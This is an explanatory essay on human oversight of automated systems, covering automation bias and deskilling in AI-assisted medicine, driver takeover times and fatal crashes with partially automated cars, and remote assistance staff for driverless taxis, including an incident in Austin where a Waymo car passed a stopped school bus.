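Making doctors think harder also doesn't give them knowledge they lack. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic errors as biased thinking does, and methods that target only the bias have had inconsistent results.

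Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for human oversight. The person and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants missed the higher standard in the first block, when the AI alone would have been more accurate, and the lower one in the other three blocks, when they would have been more accurate without the AI.

A real failure would probably look different. It might develop more slowly or affect only some patients, and a doctor at the bedside could examine the patient rather than rely on one recording. The mismatched pictures also make the last block hard to interpret, because they may have both confused and warned people.

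### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

Everett and colleagues tried to make more use of the doctor's own opinion. Their version of GPT-4 produced a table showing who had suggested each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it, and the doctor could then question the AI about any of it.

Overall scores were similar whether doctors saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own answers. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

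This result is consistent with the worry about automation bias. GPT-4 was better at these cases than doctors working without it, so an order that made doctors follow it more should raise their scores. With a weaker AI, the same order could lower their scores. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its AI is compared with its staff before it can choose the best order.

If the doctor goes first, the hospital should probably keep her answer from the AI until it has produced its own. Everett and colleagues looked at 29 cases from each group. The AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had already seen them, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

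### Warning lights

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who ran the earlier trial with planted errors, tested a warning meant to tell the checker which answers are likely to be wrong. Explanations and cognitive forcing don't do this directly. They report the test in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, along with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physicians could consult if they wished. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the suggestions. Half of the physicians saw only the suggestions. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

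Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For comparison, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, though that trial used an older version of ChatGPT. The physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because the general figure is the same for every case and so gives a doctor no way to judge which suggestion to doubt.

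The traffic light would probably be less reliable in everyday practice than it was in the test. The researchers had written the errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. An error that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a gap or mistake in the kind of text all these models learned from. The other models could then repeat the error and turn the light green.

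Real errors would also be rarer than three in six. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and a doctor sees it on 1,000 answers:

| | AI wrong half the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 450 | 135 |
| of which on wrong answers | 400 | 40 |
| Chance that a red light means an error | 89% | 30% |
| Wrong answers with a green light | 100 of 550 | 10 of 865 |

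With the more accurate AI, seven in ten red lights are false alarms. A doctor may learn to ignore them, as many nurses would ignore sepsis alerts that are usually wrong. But if she expects the false alarms and still takes each red light seriously, she can look closely at 135 answers instead of 1,000 and could still catch 40 of the 50 errors. She will probably miss most of the other ten, because a green light gives her little reason to look.

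### Why automation can weaken its supervisor

These remedies rely on the checker's skill staying the same. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automation can erode that skill. She was writing about people who supervise machines in factories and aircraft.

Engineers automate a process because the machine controls it better than a person does. They then leave a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and the person watching no longer controls the process by hand. When she has to take over, something out of the ordinary has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal operation requires, despite having had less practice.

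Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant can draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. The more reliable a system is, the less practice its supervisor gets, so the most reliable ones may need the most spending on training.

The argument applies to people who check AI, but not always as strongly. A radiologist who reads every image with AI still looks at hundreds of images a week, which is much more practice than a plant operator gets by watching dials. But she may be practising the wrong skill. Judging a spot the software has marked is different from searching an unmarked image, which she needs to do to find what the AI misses. A doctor who signs AI-written summaries may get little practice at summarising cases herself.

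A more accurate AI needs a more selective checker. But if Bainbridge is right, deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability through reliance on a machine, would make the checker less selective.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known medical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the video as she works. A common measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

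Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before the software arrived with those they did without AI afterwards. According to Sánchez, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

A comparison of two periods can't show that the AI caused the fall. Doctors might have come to rely on the software to point out adenomas and become worse at searching without it, but the patients could also have been different. Older people have more adenomas, for example, so a younger group would lower the detection rate even if the doctors were just as skilled. Once the software was available, doctors may also have used it for the patients they were most worried about, which would leave lower-risk patients in the group without AI. Staff, equipment or workloads could have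 changed at the same time, and a rushed doctor finds fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI before.

Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as patients' ages. They could learn more by comparing the doctors with colleagues at hospitals that had no AI during the same months. Better still, they could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test them all without it.

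Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skills but paid less attention when the software was off, because they had got used to its help. They could probably correct that habit faster than relearn a lost skill. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

A fall of this size also wouldn't mean that patients are worse off overall. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. If AI raises detection by 9 percentage points when it is on, and relying on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, patients gain on average as long as doctors use it in more than 40% of examinations. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different hospitals and neither trial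 measured whether fewer people got bowel cancer. It also leaves out a checker's main concern, which is noticing when the software is on but failing.

### Keeping in practice

A doctor is unlikely to notice her own decline. Suppose her true detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall by the usual statistical standard, her hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and another 800 from after. A decline would be even harder to detect among radiologists who screen for breast cancer, since so few of the women they screen have it. A hospital could pool results from many doctors, but then it would learn only that the group had declined.

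Regular tests on cases with known answers would be quicker, because the hospital could include as many adenomas or cancers as it likes. The scores won't match everyday performance, but the hospital could still compare each doctor's results from year to year.

Bainbridge's suggestions included letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, and training them on simulators for rare emergencies. A radiology department could do something similar by withholding the AI's answer for a random sample of images until the radiologist has written her report. Showing it to her afterwards would protect the patient if she had missed something. The department would also get a steady record of how well she reads alone.

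This gives cognitive forcing a second possible use. Schlicker and colleagues note that making an independent assessment may help doctors keep their skills, even though it didn't make them more accurate in the heart-sound experiment. Their experiment was too short to test whether it does. But doctors in Everett's trial took about a minute longer per case when they answered first (688 seconds compared with 631), although that difference could be chance. A hospital could limit any extra time by asking for an independent answer on one case in ten rather than on every case.

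Practice helps less if nobody tells the doctor how she did. The participants in the heart-sound experiment answered 40 questions without learning which answers were right, and most never realised that the AI had stopped working. A radiologist who later learns the biopsy result for each woman she recalled, and which cancers she missed, can find out where she is weaker or stronger than the AI. She then has some basis for deciding which of them to believe when they disagree.

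## Why can a driver not check an automated car in time?

A driver who doubts an automated car has to decide while the car keeps moving, whereas a radiologist who doubts the AI can usually take her time over a second look.

An automated car's driving system reads the sensors, works out a new path and adjusts the steering and speed many times a second. If a driver took three seconds to approve one of these decisions, a car at 100 km/h would travel about 83 metres before she answered, and a system that makes ten decisions a second would have made 30 more. She can still approve an occasional slow decision, such as a lane change on an empty motorway. But she can't approve each steering or braking adjustment before it happens, so she can't be a human in the loop as the radiologist is.

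The driver can only watch and step in, which makes her a human on the loop. To prevent a crash, she has to act within the time budget, which runs from a warning or the first sign of trouble until it is too late to act.

### Who watches and who takes over

SAE, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. The middle levels differ mainly in what they ask of the driver:

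| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial automation) | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once, often without a warning |
| 3 (conditional automation) | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 (high automation) | The system, on the roads and in the conditions it was built for | The system, which has to reach a safe stop by itself |

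Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. They steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road as if she were driving. In a Level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film until the car sounds an alarm.

A Level 4 car may have no one on board who could take over. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes cars with no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla put into commercial service in Austin in September 2026. The regulator is examining how Tesla certified them. Companies that run driverless cars may have remote staff to advise the cars, but the car still has to deal with sudden hazards by itself.

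### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a woman is reading on her phone in a Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h when an alarm sounds because a broken-down van is blocking her lane.

1. She notices the alarm and realises that it concerns the driving.
2. She looks up from the phone to the road.
3. She works out what is wrong: where the van is, how fast she is approaching it, and whether there is a car beside her.
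4. She decides whether to brake or change lanes.
5. She puts down the phone, moves her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedal, and acts.

Some of these steps overlap, since she can drop the phone while she looks up. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) cite their own experiment, in which drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the warning.

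Takeover time is how long a driver needs to resume control. Researchers usually measure it up to the driver's first real movement of the brake or steering wheel, but the car isn't safe at that point. Hard braking from 100 km/h takes roughly another 55 metres, so a driver who responds in three seconds needs about 138 metres to stop.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times under different conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

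Much of this spread comes from differences in urgency. Drivers took over in 2.25 seconds on average when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or they had been told to react as fast as possible. The average was 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency. Drivers with time to spare use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so the 2.25-second average is a better guide to how fast they can take over in an emergency.

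What the driver was doing beforehand also matters. In direct comparisons, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, or 37 metres of travel at 100 km/h. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, and drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to an alarm they could hear or feel than to one they could only see. Few studies tested either of these last two effects.

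Drivers in an experiment were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most of the studies put each participant through several conditions, so their average times reflect a good deal of practice. Someone whose car has driven without trouble for months would probably be slower. On the other hand, people may hurry less in a simulator than on a real road because no one can get hurt.

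Some of the studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or swerved dangerously. A newer review of 51 studies similarly found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Drivers react fastest when a crash is already close, so this doesn't mean that reacting quickly causes crashes. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they had to allow for other vehicles, but the newer review found shorter times in heavy traffic, perhaps because drivers there were more alert.

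### Why the average is the wrong figure to design for

A car designed around drivers' average response time of 2.72 seconds might warn them 3 seconds ahead, and many would respond too late.

We can roughly estimate how many. Takeover times are skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. In the studies that gave both figures, the mean was about 1.12 times the median. We assume that individual drivers' times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and follow a log-normal curve, a standard shape for skewed data, with that same ratio.

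| Time budget | Distance covered at 100 km/h | Drivers too late, per 10,000 takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (the mean) | 76 metres | about 4,050 |
| 5 seconds | 139 metres | about 660 |
| 7 seconds | 194 metres | about 140 |
| 10 seconds | 278 metres | about 16 |

These budgets allow only for the driver's first movement, so the car would still need room to brake. For only one driver in 100,000 to react too late, the budget would have to be about 19 seconds, or 525 metres.

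Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite drew broadly compatible conclusions from the experiments. One concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate. But the slowest drivers on real roads are probably slower than the curve suggests, because a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all, and studies generally left people who never responded out of their averages. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to set a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extremely rare delays that experiments of this size would never record.

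To give the driver a long time to take over, the car must also identify the problem early. This is easy when it has to hand over at a motorway exit, which is on the map, but much harder when a mattress falls off the lorry in front. A Level 3 system that depends on the driver can therefore deal well with limits it can foresee but badly with surprises, unless it can handle the surprises itself.

### Waiting to see whether the car will brake

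A Level 2 driver often gets no warning, so she also has to judge for herself whether the system is about to make a mistake.

Suppose a driver's automated car is approaching a stationary van at 100 km/h. A working system that brakes gently, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, must start braking about 129 metres from the van. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second every second, must start about 55 metres away. The driver's first sign of trouble is that the car hasn't started slowing at 129 metres, and she must brake hard by 55 metres to avoid a crash. At full speed, the car covers the distance between those points in 2.6 seconds.

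That is only slightly longer than the average takeover time in urgent situations, and this driver has to notice that something has not happened, which is harder than noticing an alarm. The same calculation gives her 1.3 seconds on a town street at 50 km/h.

If she always braked before the 129-metre point, she would catch every failure of this kind, but she would also override the system every time it was about to brake correctly. In effect, she would be driving the car herself. The more she wants to benefit from the automation, the longer she has to wait before stepping in, and waiting uses up the time she would need if the system had failed.

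### Do drivers keep watching?

All of this assumes that the driver is looking at the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies comparing Level 2 driving with ordinary driving, with 1,482 participants in total.

Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. The effect was medium-sized (a standardised difference of 0.51) and appeared both in simulators and on real roads. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel, which may sometimes help them supervise the system, but also more at other things away from the road.

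Drivers supervising an automated car had about the same mental workload as in ordinary driving (a difference of 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15), so supervising may not be a rest from driving. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers who find supervision boring look for something else to do, which could keep their total workload steady while their attention to the road falls.

The evidence on side tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker. Overall, drivers did more of them with automation, but this result came mainly from three groups of participants in simulators. On real roads, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Drivers may do more side tasks in everyday driving than these experiments suggest, because nearly all of the road studies had an experimenter in the car, which probably discouraged activities such as watching a film.

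American guidelines on in-car electronics treat a glance away from the road as distracting if it lasts more than 2 seconds. At 100 km/h the car travels 56 metres in 2 seconds, and a glance of that length could use up most of the 2.6 seconds in the example with the van.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes the setting in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The road was dry and had street lighting. Uber's experimental system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel.

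The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB report as quoted in Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It tracked her until the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reports that it first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. The system's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

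The car was travelling at about 40 miles an hour (64 km/h), so it was about 100 metres away when the system first detected her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 21 metres away, slightly less than the distance it needed to stop even if it braked hard immediately. No driver could have responded in time to a warning given that late.

But an operator who had been watching the road could probably have prevented the crash. If she had seen Herzberg when the sensors detected her, and taken the average 2.72 seconds to respond, she would still have had about 50 metres to brake, about twice what she needed. The operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, so a long shift doesn't explain the lapse.

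Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was in control and relied on the operator to step in if the system failed, so this backup failed if one person was distracted. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its operators. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That change removes the need for a fast human response, which seems a better remedy than asking operators to try harder.

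Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Rules on human oversight need to address whether the law should blame the person nearest the machine.

### Supervised cars on public roads

Uber's operator supervised the car as a job, but the people who supervise a Tesla or a Ford are ordinary customers. In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. In both crashes, the car hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers had relied too much on the system.

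In the first crash, in San Antonio in February 2024, the Ford hit a stationary Honda in the middle lane of a motorway and killed its driver. The second, in Philadelphia a week later, killed the drivers of two stopped cars. Moments earlier, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars. NTSB found that the Ford's driver failed to respond because they were impaired by alcohol. A sober driver might have done better, but any system that relies on supervision will sometimes have a drunk or sleepy supervisor. The agency asked for better driver monitoring and stronger federal standards.

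Tesla's driving system, FSD, may give even an attentive driver too little warning. It relies on cameras, which sun glare, dust or fog can blind. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras could not see properly, or alerted the driver only immediately before the collision. In some, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a software update might have affected three of the nine.

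The regulator has moved the case to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million Teslas, a required step before it can seek a recall, but has not yet concluded that the cars are defective (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). A separate investigation covers 58 incidents in which cars using FSD broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights, according to Electrek. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in crashes where federal filings list one of Tesla's systems as engaged. The public versions of these records omit much of the detail, so they are poor evidence of what the system or the driver did wrong.

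A cabin camera can detect when a driver looks away and trigger an alarm, but some drivers get around it. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese summary of an NBC News investigation, describes dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Some owners had covered the camera with a folded banknote or worn sunglasses to confuse it. An American congressman also objected to a message telling drowsy drivers to stay focused while using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, because he thought it could encourage tired drivers to switch the system on.

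Tesla released its latest version to a first group of customers in November 2026. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the camera that monitors drivers now works better when they wear hats or sunglasses, but the monitoring is less strict in the settings for faster driving. Less strict monitoring gives drivers fewer needless alarms but lets them look away for longer.

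### Tesla's reply: fewer crashes

Tesla argues that supervised automation makes driving safer. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the company's figures for North America over 12 months. Cars using FSD travelled 6,006,200 miles per major collision, about nine times Tesla's estimate of 660,164 miles for the average American driver. No independent party has audited these figures.

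Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that Tesla counted 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles driven with FSD. A collision is major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. It counts against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash, even if the driver had taken over by then. This rule is sensible because a system that handed control to the driver just before every crash would otherwise have a perfect record.

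The comparison with the average driver is less convincing:

| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Older Tesla driven by hand, without them | 845,915 |
| Estimated US average | 660,164 |

Teslas driven by hand, with features such as automatic emergency braking, do three times as well as the average. FSD can account for at most the remaining factor of three, and probably less, because drivers choose when to use it and may prefer easier roads and better weather. If they switch it off well before a difficult junction and then crash there, the crash counts as manual driving. A fair test would compare similar drivers on similar roads.

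Even that test would measure the driver and the system together. If FSD would have a major collision every million miles without supervision, its drivers are preventing five out of six, but if it would have one every 6 million miles, they are preventing none. Tesla says the new version improves its "critical intervention rate" 25-fold. This figure could help show how much the drivers contribute, but Tesla hasn't explained what counts as a critical intervention or what it is comparing the new version with.

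If the improvement is real, it makes supervision harder as well as less necessary. A driver who used to step in once a month would do so about once every two years, so she would get very little practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described in factories. She also couldn't judge from her own experience how far to trust the car, because at Tesla's reported rate, someone driving 12,000 miles a year would average one major collision every 500 years.

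Tesla's figures and the regulator's findings can both be right. A system may prevent many ordinary crashes, such as those caused by tired or careless drivers, and still fail in low sun without giving its supervisor time to react. The overall crash rate matters most to someone choosing between FSD and driving by hand, but the crashes in which the supervisor had no time to react are more informative about whether human supervision makes the system safe.

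### Missile defence

Missile defence can leave as little time as driving does. Suppose a missile flying at 900 metres a second comes over a ship's horizon 27 kilometres away. It will arrive in 30 seconds. If the ship needs 5 seconds to track it and an interceptor needs 15 to reach it at a safe distance, the crew has 10 seconds to decide whether to fire, or 2.5 seconds per missile if four arrive together.

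Some defensive weapons therefore have an automatic mode. The crew decides beforehand when to switch it on and what it may fire at, then watches and can stop it. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2012 US Defense Department directive that requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it specifically allows supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

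Like the driver approaching the van, the crew member who watches such a weapon has only seconds to tell a correct decision from a mistake. If she wrongly stops the weapon, a missile may hit the ship, and if she fails to stop it in time, the weapon may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

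## What do remote staff do for driverless cars?

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote staff, mostly to answer questions when the software can't interpret a situation. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the staff give advice while the car keeps driving itself. The car still has to deal with sudden hazards by itself.

### One request for help

Suppose a driverless car reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the software can't tell which lane they close. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses this example to explain how the driverless taxi company, part of Google's parent Alphabet, deals with such cases:

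1. The software sends a question to the remote staff, asking which lane the cones close.
2. An agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. She can rewind the video to see what happened just before.
3. She answers the question. In harder cases, she can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to follow.
4. The software compares her advice with what the sensors show at that moment, and then follows it or does something else.

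The software controls the car throughout, and the scene may change before the agent answers. If a lorry that was hiding half the cones drives off, the car may no longer need her help.

### The person as adviser

In a hospital, the AI advises the radiologist, who makes the decision. Remote assistance for driverless cars reverses these roles, because the software decides when to consult a person and whether to use the answer. Aurora's driverless lorries work the same way, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Aurora's remote staff can't steer or brake, and a lorry acts on their suggestions only if it can do so safely.

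A weakness of this arrangement is that the staff help only with problems the software detects. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests. If the software classifies a flooded road as merely wet, that won't trigger a request. NHTSA (2026) describes a recall of Waymo cars whose software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Remote staff can't prevent that unless the car sends a request first.

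For some manoeuvres, though, the agent does more than advise. When one of Motional's cars meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the agent a plan, which she can approve or replace with another. May Mobility's agents approve manoeuvres that go beyond what its cars may normally do. A driver at 100 km/h can't be a human in the loop, but the agent comes close at those moments because the car has usually stopped or is moving very slowly, which gives her time to look.

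### How many cars does each agent cover?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 cars per agent, but many of those cars will be parked, charging or in a depot for cleaning at any moment.

The mileage gives a better estimate of how many cars each agent covers. Waymo's cars drove a little over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 15 miles an hour in city traffic, including stops at lights, about 1,600 are on the road at once, or 23 for each of the 70 agents. At 20 miles an hour, there are 17 cars per agent. The ratio would be higher at busy times unless Waymo also had more agents on duty then. Some of the 70 also belong to a team that handles collisions and other emergencies, which leaves fewer people for ordinary questions.

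Even an exact ratio wouldn't show how much the cars depend on people. If each request takes an agent 20 seconds, seventy agents working without a pause could answer 12,600 requests an hour, or about one for every two miles driven. But they might just as well spend most of their shifts waiting. To find out, we would need to know how often the cars send requests.

### How much does the delay matter?

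Waymo says the median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250.

Having the agent abroad adds about a fifth of a second to each exchange, because the signal has to go both ways. The agent needs much longer than that to look at the scene and reply. Waymo says the whole process takes "a matter of seconds", and in 10 seconds a car at 40 km/h travels 111 metres. Even an agent in the next street would be too slow to stop the car hitting a child who runs into the road.

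Waymo doesn't use remote assistance to avoid collisions. When one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, the car braked without remote help, according to the NTSB. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

Delay matters far more when a person steers the car remotely than when she only assists it, because steering requires her to keep reacting to what she sees. A long delay can also cause problems for remote assistance if the scene changes while the agent is looking at it, but a stopped car can usually wait for her.

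### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The companies disclosed their delays and locations to varying degrees:

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Where the agents work |
|---|---|---|
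| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 typically, 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas and California |
| Waymo | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States |

Markey's office sees serious risks in this range of delays. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The companies' figures are hard to compare because they mix medians, averages and worst cases.

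The office's concern about qualifications is easier to support. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo trains them in local American road rules, but they don't have to pass an American driving test. The other companies require an American licence, though Motional makes exceptions for a few agents who can't get one because of a disability. An agent who advises a car at a junction needs to know who has right of way, and a licence is some evidence that she does.

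None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars get human help. Most treated this as confidential or left it out of their answers. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its requests for help in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

Waymo argues in its letter to Senator Markey that the raw number of requests would be a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because they sometimes ask for confirmation when they could proceed anyway, and they resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. This is reasonable, since a car that asks often may just be cautious. But Waymo also withheld how often human advice changed what a car did, which Markey had asked for and which would be much more informative.

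Only Tesla described direct remote control of its cars as part of its service. Its agents can take control as a last resort, for example to move a car that has stopped in a dangerous place. An agent can take over only when the car is going 2 miles an hour or slower, and can't drive it faster than 10. The speed limit makes a delay less dangerous, because a car going 10 miles an hour travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla didn't disclose how long its delay is or how often its agents take control.

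Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry. His office (2026) also announced that he was preparing a bill. It would set standards for delays and for agents' location and qualifications, and require companies to report more.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would not act on dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

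A school bus had stopped on a road in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers were not allowed to pass. A Waymo car with nobody inside came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The software then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

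Markey's office suggests that the agent may have lacked an American licence or seen outdated video. A missing licence is unlikely for someone working in Michigan. Outdated video could explain her answer only if the delay was far longer than Waymo's usual 150 milliseconds, because the bus was standing still with its signals on. She may have misread the scene or answered too quickly. Waymo assesses its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage haste, but NTSB has not explained her answer.

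The case shows that a car's ability to reject advice depends on what the advice is about. In a video cited in Waymo's letter, an agent proposes a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. The software can check that advice because the car's sensors detect the cyclist. It can't check the answer about the school bus this way, because it sent that question to an agent only after failing to answer it. A car is therefore likely to need human advice most when it is least able to check it.

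The agent made the error described earlier, in which a human checker turns a right answer into a wrong one. The car had stopped correctly and would probably have stayed there longer without her. Companies could make such mistakes rarer by requiring a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. Wrongly passing a school bus could kill a child, which is much worse than the short wait caused by mistaking another vehicle for one.

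Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had already objected to Waymo's description of its remote staff as mere advisers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that they are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, thinks people should treat this partnership between humans and cars as normal. These views are compatible. Relying on people isn't shameful, but an agent whose one-word answer sends a car past a school bus has real influence over how it drives, so her training and error rate matter for safety.

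### Testing before release and review afterwards

Remote staff deal with only a small part of what a car does, so the company must make sure the software drives safely without them. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own figure. Unlike Tesla's figures for supervised driving, it doesn't reflect help from a person behind the wheel, but it does include any benefit from remote assistance.

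Waymo tests each new version of its software before release, including whether the car rejects unsafe paths that an agent suggests. But tests can miss problems, as happened earlier with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes an August 2025 version that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a side effect, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software treated it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

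Waymo found the problem by reviewing what its cars did on the road. The first known case was on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. They tested a correction and installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations for this fault but had caused no collisions.

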